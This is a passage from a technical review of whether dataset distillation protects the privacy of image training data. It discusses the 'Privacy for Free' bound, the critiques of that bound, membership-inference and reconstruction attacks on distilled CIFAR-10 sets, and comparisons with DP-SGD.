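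$$s_i^* = s_i + \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} x - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j} s_j.$$

In other words, each synthetic image is its starting point, shifted so that the set has the real mean.

This is why the starting records 2 and 6 never moved in the earlier example, where the real values were 2, 4 and 6. If the distiller starts from 2 and 4 instead, both values shift by 1 and the published set is 3 and 5. Neither value matches its starting record, but someone who knows that one of the starting records was 2 can work out the other. Random starting values of −1 and 1 also end at 3 and 5, but then the published values depend on the real data only through its mean.

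For photographs, the shift is small. If a pixel's brightness typically varies between photos by a quarter of its full range, its mean over 50 random photos differs from its mean over the whole class by about 3.5% of that range. Every distilled photo gets the same small correction and is otherwise unchanged. Dong and colleagues themselves conclude that with more than about 50 images, each distilled image is nearly identical to the real one it started from, and that initialisation with real data can expose those records.

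Starting from noise avoids this problem, but the distilled set is then only noise centred on the average image of each class. Dong and colleagues trained networks on such images, distilled from CIFAR-10 with linear features, and reached about 27% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Carlini and colleagues object that a method that only recentres its starting images can't be very useful for training. Many people centre their data beforehand, and the method then leaves the noise unchanged.

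Practical distribution matching uses convolutional networks, and the formula doesn't hold for them. Dong and colleagues try to extend it to a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and find that weighted versions of the two means still coincide. However, their derivation treats each unit as switching on or off independently for each image, although similar images tend to switch on the same units. They also measured the distance between the real and synthetic means during distillation with a convolutional network, and it shrank. This supports the idea that the means approach each other, but it doesn't limit the influence of a single record, as a privacy bound must.

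### From the formula to a privacy bound

Suppose the distiller leaves out one record $x$ that was not a starting point for any synthetic record. Let $B$ be the largest norm of any record, treated as a vector. Leaving out $x$ changes the real mean by at most $2B/|T|$, so each synthetic record moves by at most that much. If moving a record by one unit changes the network's loss on it by at most $L$, the total loss over the distilled set changes by at most $2LB|S|/|T|$.

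The next step goes from the loss to the trained model. Dong and colleagues assume that training picks weights at random, with probability

$$P(\theta \mid S) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{s \in S} \ell(\theta, s)\Big),$$

which makes weights with a low loss the most likely. They then compare the models trained with and without $x$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They conclude that it is $O(|S|/|T|)$, meaning at most some constant times the ratio of the two set sizes. Their proof leaves out a logarithm, but this is easy to repair, and the repaired argument gives a bound for every possible $\theta$:

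$$\left|\ln\frac{P(\theta \mid S)}{P(\theta \mid S')}\right| \le \frac{4LB\,|S|}{|T|},$$

where $S'$ is the set distilled without $x$. This has the same form as the budget $\varepsilon$ in differential privacy, and it gets smaller as the distilled set does.

The size of the bound in practice depends on $L$, which Dong and colleagues don't estimate. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 55, so with a distilled set 1% the size of the real one, the bound would be about $2.2L$. Even if $L$ were only 1, one record could make a given model about nine times as likely.

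The assumption about how training picks weights is a bigger problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that picking weights in this way is the exponential mechanism, a standard method for achieving differential privacy, whose $\varepsilon$ is twice the range of the loss. A network trained like that on the raw data would already be private without distillation, but ordinary training doesn't work this way. Earlier researchers had made the same assumption to design attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider that use harmless because nobody relied on the assumption for protection.

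Under the assumption, distillation tightens the guarantee by a factor of $|S|/|T|$, but only for records that were not starting points. A random sample of real records does even better by this measure, because records outside the sample have no influence on the model, but it exposes everyone in the sample.

The bound also applies only to the trained model, where the assumed randomness of training hides the effect of one record, but the curious server has the distilled set too. According to the formula, the mean of that set equals the real mean exactly, whatever the starting values. The subtraction from the EDPB's salary example therefore works here too, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. If a hospital has patients with the values 2, 4 and 6 and adds one with the value 10 between two releases, the mean rises from 4 to 5.5, and anyone who knows the number of patients can compute $4 \times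 5.5 - 3 \times 4 = 10$.

### What the attacks found

Dong and colleagues tested three methods: distribution matching, an improved form of gradient matching, and kernel inducing points. They used CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, here labelled by gender). In each test they split the data in half, distilled one half and trained a small convolutional network on the result. The simpler of their two attacks labels an image a member of the distilled half if the network's loss on it is below a threshold. They scored the attack by its advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 100.

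These are the average advantages in per cent over ten runs, for a distillation ratio of 0.01:

| Training data | Attacker must tell apart | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | Selected images and other members | 21.00 | 92.80 | 84.00 |
| Distribution matching, real start | Starting images and other members | 83.67 | 64.20 | 47.00 |
| Gradient matching, real start | Starting images and other members | 81.60 | 56.60 | 28.00 |
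| Kernel inducing points, real start | Starting images and other members | 70.00 | 51.40 | 25.00 |
| Distribution matching, noise start | Members and non-members | −0.29 | 1.06 | −0.56 |
| Gradient matching, noise start | Members and non-members | 0.52 | 1.27 | −1.16 |
| Kernel inducing points, noise start | Members and non-members | −0.95 | 0.25 | −1.51 |

Starting distillation from real images clearly exposed those images. On FashionMNIST, the attack was much more successful against distilled images than against a plain sample of real ones. Dong and colleagues suspect that distilled images contain extra features, which networks memorise easily. As a countermeasure, they suggest starting from records that are hard to attack. In their conference slides, they again warn that starting images can leak.

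When distillation started from noise, the same attack did no better than guessing. Dong and colleagues also ran LiRA, a stronger attack based on likelihood ratios, against distribution matching and kernel inducing points. For distribution matching, they made 256 distilled sets and trained a model on each. LiRA did barely better than guessing, with an AUC below 0.51 on every dataset (0.5 is chance).

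These scores should be read cautiously, because the same paper shows that a model can pass this test even when the source of its training data leaks. Dong and colleagues ran the simple attack on models trained with images from an ordinary image generator, which has no privacy protection, and the advantage was again about zero. When they attacked the generator itself on CelebA, the advantage was 23%. They report no comparable attack on the distilled images, apart from a search for the real faces that looked most similar, which had similar outlines but different eyes and other details.

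### The disputed baseline

Showing that distillation improves privacy requires comparing it with a simpler method, and the obvious one is training on a random 1% of the real images. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues reported an attacker's advantage of 92.8% against this baseline and 1.06% against distribution matching started from noise. Carlini and colleagues say the 92.8% is wrong and should be 1.6%.

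Dong and colleagues used different tests for the baseline and for noise-started distillation. For the baseline, they tested whether an attacker could tell the selected images from an equal number of members that weren't selected. This is easy because the network trained on the selected images but not on the others. For noise-started distillation, they tested whether an attacker could tell all members from non-members. When Carlini and colleagues ran this second test on the baseline, the attacker could still recognise the few selected images but had no way to identify the other members, so the advantage almost disappeared.

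The score for distribution matching was 1.06% ± 1.20, so it isn't significantly better than 1.6%. This removes the main experimental evidence that distillation makes training more private.

Carlini and colleagues also state that no attack can be expected to gain more than 2% against the baseline if the network trains on 1% of the members. By their own definition, the limit would be 1%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, of which 25,000 are members in this test, so the network would train on 250. At best, an attacker recognises those 250 and calls every other image a non-member. It is then right about 25,250 images, or 50.5%, which is an advantage of 1%. The limit is 2% if the network trains on 500 images, which is 1% of the whole collection. Dong and colleagues treat a ratio of 0.01 as 50 images for each of the ten classes, or 500 in total, and the measured 1.6% also fits 500 better. The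 objection holds with either limit.

Dong and colleagues printed the 92.8% beside the results for distillation from real images, which they had measured in the same way, and mentioned that the set-up differed. That comparison is valid. Carlini and colleagues call those results comparable to the baseline, but this is loose, since they were 64.2% against 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 83.7% against 21.0% on FashionMNIST. Dong and colleagues' paper did, however, lack a proper baseline for the noise-started sets, on which its main claim depends.

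Average advantage may also be unfair to distillation. A random subset exposes 500 people almost completely and nobody else, while a noise-started distilled set may not expose anyone that badly, yet both can have an average advantage of about 1%. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate would distinguish them better, and the random subset would probably look worse. LiRA did little better than guessing against noise-started sets at such low rates, which counts in favour of distillation, but Carlini and colleagues don't compare the two methods this way.

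### Why the empirical epsilon misleads

Dong and colleagues also wanted to compare distillation with generators that satisfy differential privacy. Distillation has no $\varepsilon$, so they estimated one from LiRA's results:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \ln\frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

For distribution matching on FashionMNIST, they reported $\hat\varepsilon = 2.30$, the natural logarithm of 10, so at one setting the attack labelled members as members ten times as often as it mislabelled non-members as members. Networks trained on these distilled sets reached 81% to 86% accuracy, depending on the size of the set. The best of the private generators reached 70.9%, with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10. On paper, distillation had higher accuracy and a smaller privacy budget.

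But $\hat\varepsilon$ is only a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$, so it can't serve as a privacy budget. Differential privacy limits this ratio for every attack, so an attack that achieves a ratio of 10 proves that the true $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.30 (ignoring the small allowance $\delta$). It can't prove that $\varepsilon$ is at most 2.30, since a better attack might achieve a higher ratio. A useless attack would give $\hat\varepsilon = 0$, the same value that perfect privacy would give.

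Carlini and colleagues add that 2.30 isn't a reliable minimum either, because it comes from a single point on one curve. At very low false positive rates, such a ratio can depend on a handful of images. For example, if an attack is tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, and labels ten images as members correctly and one falsely, the estimate is 2.30. One more false label would reduce it to 1.61. Earlier work that estimated $\varepsilon$ from attacks used 95% confidence limits to avoid mistaking chance results for leakage.

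An average can also hide a group who are fully exposed. Suppose an attacker can identify the members of one recognisable tenth of the population without error and guesses by coin toss for everyone else. The attacker then correctly identifies 55% of members and wrongly labels 45% of non-members as members. The ratio of these rates is 1.22 and $\hat\varepsilon$ is only 0.2, even though the people in that tenth have no privacy and differential privacy would have to protect them too.

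Dong and colleagues write that $\hat\varepsilon$ is not equivalent to the real budget, but argue that comparing the two makes sense if membership attacks on the finished model are the only threat. They also regard differential privacy as stricter than necessary, since it protects against someone who can watch the generator being trained. The slides for their talk contain a note that the two budgets are there "not for comparison". A data owner can reasonably decide to defend only against known attacks, but this gives no protection against better attacks developed later, and a published dataset can't be recalled.

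### A better-established alternative

Carlini and colleagues argue that private generators were the wrong competitor anyway. Someone who only needs a private model can train it directly on the real data with DP-SGD. They compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, training two new models with the network that Dong and colleagues had used and taking two others from earlier papers:

| Method | Accuracy | Proven $\varepsilon$ | Attack advantage |
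|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, noise start | 59% | None | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, same network, very little noise | 77% | None of practical use (over 5,000) | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
| DP-SGD, earlier paper from 2020 | 64% | 2 | Below 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, earlier paper from 2022 | 66% | 2 | Below 0.8% |

The two earlier models are the strongest evidence because they are more accurate than distillation and have a meaningful guarantee. The 77% model is not an example of provable privacy, and even $\varepsilon = 8$ allows one record to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. Carlini and colleagues write that DP-SGD wins "along every dimension". This is an overstatement for the two models they trained themselves, which had a higher measured attack advantage than distillation, although the paper puts the difference within the margin of error.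 The paper doesn't explain the 0.8% figure, which can't follow from the guarantee because $\varepsilon = 2$ only limits the advantage to about 76%.

Distillation also lowered accuracy. Carlini and colleagues compare the 59% accuracy reached on the distilled data with the more than 96% that the best models reach on the full data, a gap of at least 37 points. Some of this gap is due to the small network, which reaches about 85% even when trained on all the real images. Distillation itself accounts for about 26 points.

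However, DP-SGD produces one finished model, and some recipients want data. In *Differentially Private Dataset Condensation*, Zheng and Li (2024) give the example of a company that wants to test its confidential training methods on other people's data. DP-SGD doesn't meet that need, so they developed distillation methods with proven privacy guarantees.

### One extra photo

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether practical distribution matching satisfies differential privacy. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 that were identical except that one kept a single photo of class zero and the other kept two. They distilled each version many times, starting from noise and making the same number of synthetic images each time, and trained a classifier on each result. An attacker who queried the classifiers with the extra photo could tell every time whether it had been in the data.

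When a class has only one real photo, every synthetic image in the class has to resemble it. In the linear formula, the mean of the synthetic images would be exactly that photo. With two real photos, the synthetic images contain information about both.

This result shows that distribution matching has no useful differential privacy guarantee, because such a guarantee must hold for every dataset, including unusual ones. It doesn't contradict the theorem in *Privacy for Free*, which requires many more real records than synthetic ones. The dataset is artificial, but small classes are common in medicine. If a hospital has two patients with a rare diagnosis and distils its records by diagnosis, those patients' records would be in much the same position as the two photos.

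### After the dispute

Dong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The only preprint version of *Privacy for Free* is from 1 June 2022, before the criticism. In May 2026, Sony AI's page for the paper still had the original claim, without a correction. Lyu worked at Sony AI, and Dong had been an intern there.

Other researchers have mostly sided with the critics. Zheng and Li call the claimed connection to differential privacy "problematic". In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) say the theoretical analysis is incorrect and fault the experiments for not testing the most vulnerable records. The assumption that distilled data is private has persisted, though, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues were still arguing against it in March 2026 in *Turning Black Box into White Box*.

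## How much do distilled datasets reveal under strict tests?

Many early privacy tests of distilled data averaged attack results over all the records. For example, *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022) reports AUC scores close to guessing for attacks on models trained on 500 distilled images of digits or clothing. Such averages can hide a few badly exposed people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramer (2024) found this problem in tests of many other privacy defences, along with weak attacks and unfair comparisons with DP-SGD. They proposed a stricter protocol, under which attacks succeeded 7 to 53 times as often as in the original tests, according to *Paper highlight*, Ted's blog post about their work.

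Zhao and Zhang applied this protocol to dataset distillation in 2025 and found that the leakage came almost entirely from the real images used as starting points. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a new attack that seemed to identify most of the other records too.

### An audit of the most exposed records

Zhao and Zhang gave wrong labels to 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Mislabelled images are easy to attack because a network can only learn their labels by memorising them. If a photo of a cat is labelled "dog", a network trained on it will give "dog" a much higher score than a network that never saw it, which will probably predict "cat". When they trained networks on the real data in the ordinary way, the attack identified every mislabelled image.

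Zhao and Zhang made 32 versions of the real set for each distillation method. Each mislabelled image was in 16 of them, and the other 49,500 images were in all 32. They distilled every version to 1,000 images per class, about a fifth of its original size. This is much larger than most distilled sets, but they wanted models with roughly 80% accuracy, because results from poor models can be misleading. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each distilled set and attacked it with LiRA. The attacker could query the trained network but couldn't see the distilled images.

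The starting images were private CIFAR-10 images, random noise, or images from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. CINIC-10 includes all of CIFAR-10, so Zhao and Zhang used only its images that are not in CIFAR-10. The table also shows three kinds of training without distillation.

| Training data or method | Starting images | Test accuracy (%) | True positives at 0.1% false positives (%) |
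|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.33 | 18.02 |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52 | 0.24 |
| Distribution matching | Outside | 75.00 | 0.18 |
| Improved gradient matching (DSA) | Private | 84.43 | 17.74 |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Private | 81.81 | 1.51 |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Outside | 80.42 | 0.18 |
| Later trajectory matching (DATM) | Private | 84.54 | 1.29 |
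| All real images | – | 94.78 | 100.00 |
| 20,000 chosen real images | – | 92.57 | 72.94 |
| DP-SGD, more private setting | – | 83.26 | 0.40 |
| DP-SGD, more accurate setting | – | 90.36 | 9.31 |

The missing combinations were too inaccurate to be worth attacking. Guessing would identify 0.1% of members, so the sets that started from noise or outside images leaked very little. The small differences between them mean little. Each of the 500 mislabelled images was a member in 16 versions, which gives 8,000 cases. If the results pool all of these, 0.18% is about 14 correct identifications and 0.24% is about 19, compared with 8 for guessing.

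Distribution matching lost 9 to 12 points of accuracy when it did not start from private images. Trajectory matching lost only 1.4 points, so starting from outside images looks like a good choice for that method if the distiller can find suitable ones, though there may be none for a rare disease.

### Why the starting images leak

Zhao and Zhang also split the mislabelled images into those that had served as starting points and those that hadn't:

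| | Distribution matching | DSA | MTT | DATM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting images identified (%) | 88.89 | 88.70 | 7.02 | 36.05 |
| Other members identified (%) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Distillation started from about a fifth of the real images. If a fifth of the mislabelled members leak at 88.89% and the rest at 0.16%, the average is 17.9%, close to the 18.02% Zhao and Zhang measured for distribution matching. So distillation barely protected the images it started from, while the attack did little better than guessing on the others.

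The same calculation for DATM gives 7.4%, far above the measured 1.29%. The two figures agree only if about 3% of the mislabelled images were starting points, rather than 20%. DATM may have avoided mislabelled images, for instance by starting only from images that a trained network classifies correctly. If so, its low overall score partly reflects which images it selected, and the mislabelled images it did select were still at serious privacy risk.

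Zhao and Zhang explain why the matching step adds so little leakage. Distribution matching uses untrained networks, which haven't memorised anything, and one odd image barely changes the average of a class with 5,000 images. Gradient and trajectory matching train networks on the real data, but these networks take a while to memorise mislabelled images. DSA trains for only a few steps, and MTT and DATM match the early and middle parts of training, before the networks have firmly memorised the wrong labels.

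This reasoning depends on large classes and early training. A mislabelled image is a hard case for ordinary training, but it may not be the hardest for distillation. For example, Carlini and colleagues always detected the extra photo in their tiny class, even though they started from noise. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that other records might be more exposed than their mislabelled ones, so their 0.24% is not an upper limit for very small classes.

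### Copies that the attack misses

When both methods started from private images, MTT had a much lower leakage score than distribution matching, but many of its synthetic images visibly copy private ones. Zhao and Zhang show the copies beside the originals and conclude that starting MTT from private images completely exposes those private images, despite the low score.

Their explanation is that MTT changes an image's pixels enough for a network to treat the result as a separate example, though a person still sees the same picture. Suppose MTT starts from the cat labelled "dog". The network memorises the altered picture as a dog, but when the attacker queries it with the original photo, it responds much as it would to any cat it had never seen, so its response gives no sign of membership. LiRA also queries the network with flipped and slightly shifted versions of the photo, because networks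 usually train on those, but not with MTT's changes, which are hard to reproduce.

A low membership score for the model therefore doesn't protect anyone from the recipient of the distilled set, who can look at the images directly.

Zhao and Zhang used a program that detects plagiarised pictures to search for copies of private images in distilled sets that started from outside images. The program turns each image into 512 numbers and finds the private images with the most similar numbers. They show the three closest matches for a selection of synthetic images, and none of the matches looks like its synthetic image. They don't report how often copies occur across the whole set, so a few could have gone unnoticed.

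Synthetic images that look nothing like private ones can still leak information about them. Zhao and Zhang tested a form of model distillation in which a generator creates images and a teacher network, trained on private data, labels them for a student network. In one example, a generated image had a structural similarity of only 0.17 to a private image (1 means identical), but the teacher's outputs for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. Although the student was never trained on private images, the attack identified 43.38% of the mislabelled members. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, that membership can leak through a teacher's outputs on other people's data.

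Soft labels in distilled sets are also outputs of a teacher model. Neither Zhao and Zhang nor Chen and colleagues tested SRe2L or similar decoupled methods, which get most of their accuracy from soft labels. The low leakage of distribution matching initialized from noise may not hold for these methods.

### Comparison with DP-SGD

Zhao and Zhang conclude that DP-SGD offers the best balance of privacy, accuracy and computing time. It clearly beats distribution matching from private images, which was about as accurate but leaked 45 times as much. The case against MTT from outside images is weaker, because DP-SGD was 2.8 points more accurate but also leaked more (0.40%, compared with 0.18% for MTT). Zhao and Zhang don't report a DP-SGD model tuned to the same accuracy as MTT, which would have made the comparison clearer.

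The methods differed far more in computing time. DP-SGD took 0.4 times as long as ordinary training, and MTT from outside images took about 40 times as long. Distillation makes up for some of the extra time because a recipient can train many models on a distilled set, while DP-SGD produces only one.

These DP-SGD models have no meaningful privacy guarantee, because their budgets are about $\varepsilon = 4.4 \times 10^7$ for the more private setting and $1.8 \times 10^8$ for the more accurate one. Even the smaller budget allows one record to make an outcome more likely by a factor with about 19 million digits. As with distillation, the evidence that these models are private is that a good attack failed. Aerni and colleagues had found that such loosely tuned DP-SGD also beats many other defences in practice. Clipping probably explains part of this, since it works even with hardly any noise.

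### The Information Revelation Attack

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who has downloaded or bought a distilled set and can collect similar public images. They argue that trajectory matching is especially risky because it makes a network trained on the synthetic data follow the same path as one trained on the real data. An attacker who trains on the distilled set would get a network much like the distiller's own and could examine every layer. They tested a three-stage attack on MTT, DATM and three related methods, each with four network designs.

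In the first stage, the attacker tries to identify the method and network used to distill the set. Different methods and networks produce different loss curves, which show how the loss falls during training. Chen and colleagues collected 500 curves for each of the 20 combinations and trained a classifier to tell the combinations apart. Its accuracy was usually above 75%, compared with 5% for guessing.

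They support this stage with a theorem which says that two nearly identical datasets produce nearly identical training runs. If corresponding images differ by less than $\delta$, the weights after $t$ steps differ by at most

$$\left[\left(1 + \eta\sqrt{m}\,(4L_1^2 + 2L_2)\right)^t - 1\right]\delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ is the number of weights, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how sharply the network's outputs and their slopes can change. The bound is correct but very loose. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, a step size of 0.01 and both constants equal to 1, the bracket exceeds $10^{23}$ after ten steps. It also has no bearing on whether anyone can identify a member.

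The 75% figure may also be too high. Ten thousand separate distillations would have taken an enormous amount of compute, so many of the curves probably come from training repeatedly on the same few distilled sets. The classifier could then have learned to recognise those sets instead of the methods that produced them.

In the second stage, the attacker trains a local network on the distilled set to imitate the distiller's network. The attacker then runs images labelled as members or non-members through this local network and records the output of every layer. A second, smaller network learns to predict membership from these outputs. On CIFAR-10, it identified between 3.2% and 77.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, depending on the method, the network and the size of the distilled set. The best results were 30.1% on CIFAR-100 and 19.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. All three top scores came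 from distilled sets of 10,000 images, with fewer images per class for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues didn't need the first stage for this. They always used a ResNet-18 as the local network and found that the distiller's choice of network design made little difference.

In the third stage, the attacker tries to reconstruct real images with a diffusion model trained on the attacker's public images. The attacker uses the local network to steer the model toward images that belong to the intended class and that change the local network's weights in much the same way as the distilled set did. On CIFAR-10, up to 95% of the results counted as successes.

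An image counts as a success here if a network trained on the real data assigns it to the intended class. A convincing picture of a cat would count even if it resembled no photo in the real set. Chen and colleagues also used a network's features to measure how close each generated image was to the nearest real one. But they don't say how close an ordinary new photo would be, so the distances are hard to interpret. When they removed both kinds of steering, the success rate fell from 94% to 47%. The drop shows that the local network helps produce images of the right class, but not that anyone's record can be recovered.

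### Did the attack recognise members?

The two studies can be compared directly. Both tested MTT and DATM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images per class, distilled with a small convolutional network, and attacked a ResNet-18.

| | Zhao and Zhang | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members tested | Mislabelled images | Ordinary images |
| Attacker uses | The model's final outputs | The outputs of every layer |
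| Non-members | The same images, when left out | Apparently images from CINIC-10 |
| MTT: accuracy / true positives | 81.81% / 1.51% | 63.9% / 19.5% |
| DATM: accuracy / true positives | 84.54% / 1.29% | 81.7% / 77.6% |

Chen and colleagues report 13 times as much leakage for MTT and 60 times as much for DATM, even though ordinary images should be harder to identify than mislabelled ones. Starting images can't explain the gap, because with 100 images per class they could account for at most 1,000 of the 40,000 distilled records (2.5%), and the attack still reached 76% in one test of DATM. If the attack works as described, most of the records it identifies were never starting images, and Zhao and Zhang had found such records to be almost perfectly safe.

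The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of members and non-members. The attacker needs labelled examples of both to train its classifier, but in this scenario it has no access to the real set. Chen and colleagues therefore split the CIFAR-10 training images, distilling 80% of them and giving the attacker the other 20% "as the member samples". Those images weren't members, because they played no part in the distillation.

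The non-members probably came from CINIC-10, which Chen and colleagues list as their auxiliary dataset for CIFAR-10, although they never say so outright. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) built CINIC-10 from the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photos. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, they warn that the two parts may be distributed differently. The ImageNet photos are noisier and less neatly cropped, and some fit their class poorly, such as goats in the deer class. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses the ImageNet part to test how well models perform when the image source changes, and *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) treats the two parts as separate distributions.

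A classifier trained on such examples can score well by learning to tell CIFAR-10 photos from ImageNet photos, without learning anything about membership. This would also explain why the attack needs the inner layers, which respond to features such as sharpness and cropping. In one test on CIFAR-10, the true positive rate fell from 53.1% to 3.3% when Chen and colleagues gave the classifier only the final outputs. A difference between image sources would explain this drop as well as their own interpretation, which is that it proves how useful a full copy of the model is.

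If Chen and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 images in CINIC-10, 22% of the non-members would have looked exactly like members to a classifier that only recognised the source. Such a classifier could get at most 89% of its answers right on a balanced test, but they report up to 94%. They don't mention removing those images, though doing so is easy because the filenames show where each one came from. If they didn't remove them, the classifier must have picked up something other than the source.

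The result on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to dismiss. The attack still found up to 19.7% of members there, even though the Tiny-ImageNet images and the auxiliary ones both come from ImageNet. But the auxiliary set covers 800 additional classes, and Chen and colleagues cropped its images to 64 by 64 pixels themselves, so a classifier could have used those differences too.

Researchers could easily check this by running the same classifier on a network that had never trained on the distilled set. If it still identified 78% of the members, it would be recognising the source of the images. A better test would follow Zhao and Zhang in using the same images both in and out of the real set. Until someone does this, the 78% is not good evidence that distilled sets reveal their members. Zhao and Zhang's result for records that were not starting images is more reliable, though it doesn't cover attackers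 who use the network's inner layers or the distilled images themselves.

### Do better distilled sets leak more?

Chen and colleagues also found that distilled sets leaked more when the networks trained on them were more accurate. With SelMatch, one of the newer methods, going from 100 to 1,000 images per class raised accuracy from 78.2% to 83.2% and the true positive rate from 45.7% to 74.8%. DATM with a ResNet-18 was an exception, leaking slightly less at 1,000 images per class than at 100. A more accurate network would also be better at telling two sources of photos apart, so the trend could appear even if nothing leaked. Zhao and Zhang's version of MTT was 18 points more accurate than Chen and colleagues' but leaked far less in their test.

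*A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) provides independent evidence that leakage rises with the size of the distilled set relative to the real one. It also found that sets that started from real images were riskier. The highest AUC was 98.07%, for a method called IDC with a distilled set a quarter the size of the real one. An attacker who could recognise only a quarter of the members and had to guess about the rest would reach an AUC of 62.5%. The gap between these figures doesn't necessarily show that IDC leaks more than its starting images, because IDC usually packs four shrunken pictures into each synthetic image. A quarter-size set therefore has room for every real record to be a starting image.

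### Reconstructing images from a trained network

Unlike membership attacks, which need a candidate record to test, reconstruction attacks try to produce the record itself. *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2024) recovered training images from a network's weights and found a close mathematical link between reconstruction and distillation.

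They rely on an approximation that works well for very wide networks, whose weights move only slightly during training. The total change in the weights is then a weighted sum of one gradient per training image:

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x_j).$$

Here $f_{\theta_0}(x_j)$ is the untrained network's output for image $x_j$, and $\alpha_j$ measures how much that image contributed. An attacker who knows the weights before and after training can compute $\Delta\theta$, then start with made-up images and coefficients and adjust them until the two sides of the equation agree. Loo and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks and images scaled to the same length, a perfect match recovers the whole training set.

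Networks used in practice are less exposed. Loo and colleagues mostly tested simple networks with two hidden layers, trained on up to 500 images to separate odd digits from even ones or animals from vehicles. The best reconstructions looked the same as the originals apart from a little noise. Wider networks and smaller training sets made the attack easier. With 200 digits and 1,024 units per layer, it recovered about 80 of the images well, and quality dropped sharply for the rest. On a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a few new photos, it recovered some of those photos, but poorly.

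Unusual images were the easiest to recover. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ equals the network's error on an image summed over training, so an image that takes longer to learn leaves a larger trace in the weights. Removing the most exposed images doesn't solve the problem, because when Loo and colleagues repeatedly removed the 20 easiest to reconstruct and retrained the network, others became easy to reconstruct.

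The link with distillation appears when the attacker tries to recover fewer images than the network was trained on. Loo and colleagues searched for 20 images that would account for the weights of a network trained on 500. Most of the resulting images looked like class averages instead of particular photos, and they worked as a distilled set. For digits, new networks trained on them reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 500 images and 73.5% for 20 random ones. For animals and vehicles, the gain over random images was small, 72.0% compared with 70.4%.

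In the infinitely wide case, Loo and colleagues show that the reconstruction loss is

$$\left\|y_T - K_{TR}K_{RR}^{-1}y_R\right\|^2_{K_{TT}^{-1}} + \lambda,$$

where $R$ is the set of recovered images and $\lambda$ now stands for an extra term that is never negative. The first part is the loss for kernel inducing points with a different way of weighting the real images. The extra term measures how much the recovered images vary in ways that the training images can't explain. It is zero if every recovered image is a copy of a training image, so this loss favours copies in a way that ordinary kernel inducing points do not. That may be why their distillation method based on it sometimes reproduced training images, while kernel inducing points did not.

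So the same optimisation can produce either individual records or blurred averages, depending largely on how many images it can use. This is another reason to worry about classes with few real records.

Someone who has only a distilled set can't use the attack directly, because it needs the weights of a network trained on the real data, from both before and after training. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) shows that query access to the model is enough, but only for kernel methods. If the recipient trains a network on the distilled set, attacking that network would recover the distilled images, which the recipient already has. The first version of Loo and colleagues' paper had a more confident title, *Dataset Distillation Fixes Dataset Reconstruction Attacks* (2023). Training on distilled images can keep the real ones from someone who steals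 the finished model, but it doesn't limit what the distilled images themselves reveal.

### Testing the released data

Some researchers still infer privacy when a much weaker kind of reconstruction gives poor results. In *Reconstruction resilient privacy-aware dataset distillation using feature distribution matching technique*, Razi, Chalapathi and Hassija distilled chest X-rays and brain scans with a diffusion model and distribution matching. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to restore it. For pneumonia X-rays, the restored images had a structural similarity of 0.76 when the autoencoder used the original data and 0.18 when it used the distilled data. They interpret the lower score as better privacy.

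But restoring distilled images with an autoencoder is not an attack on the patients whose data was distilled, because a recipient already has those images. A low score may only mean that the autoencoder had too few images to learn from, or that distilled images are hard to compress. Razi and colleagues also ran membership and attribute inference attacks, which are more relevant, but their argument relies mainly on the autoencoder.

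*Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support* (2026) checks student data by searching for exact copies, measuring distances to the nearest real record, and testing whether someone could infer a student's private attributes. The paper describes these checks as a screen before release, not a full privacy audit, and states that they can't replace a mathematical privacy budget.

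*Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) proposes a statistical audit that needs only the released synthetic data, whatever algorithm produced it. Such an audit would suit distilled sets because it examines what the recipient receives. It could catch the copies MTT makes of its starting images, which an attack on the trained model mostly missed.

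## Can distillation be made differentially private, and at what cost?

Distillation can be made differentially private by letting the real records affect the synthetic images only through measurements that limit each record's influence and include random noise. This provides a proof of privacy, which a failed attack on a distilled set does not. The guarantee covers the images themselves, which the recipient can inspect, and any model trained on them. It also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends mostly on what the distiller measures and how often.

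### Where the noise goes

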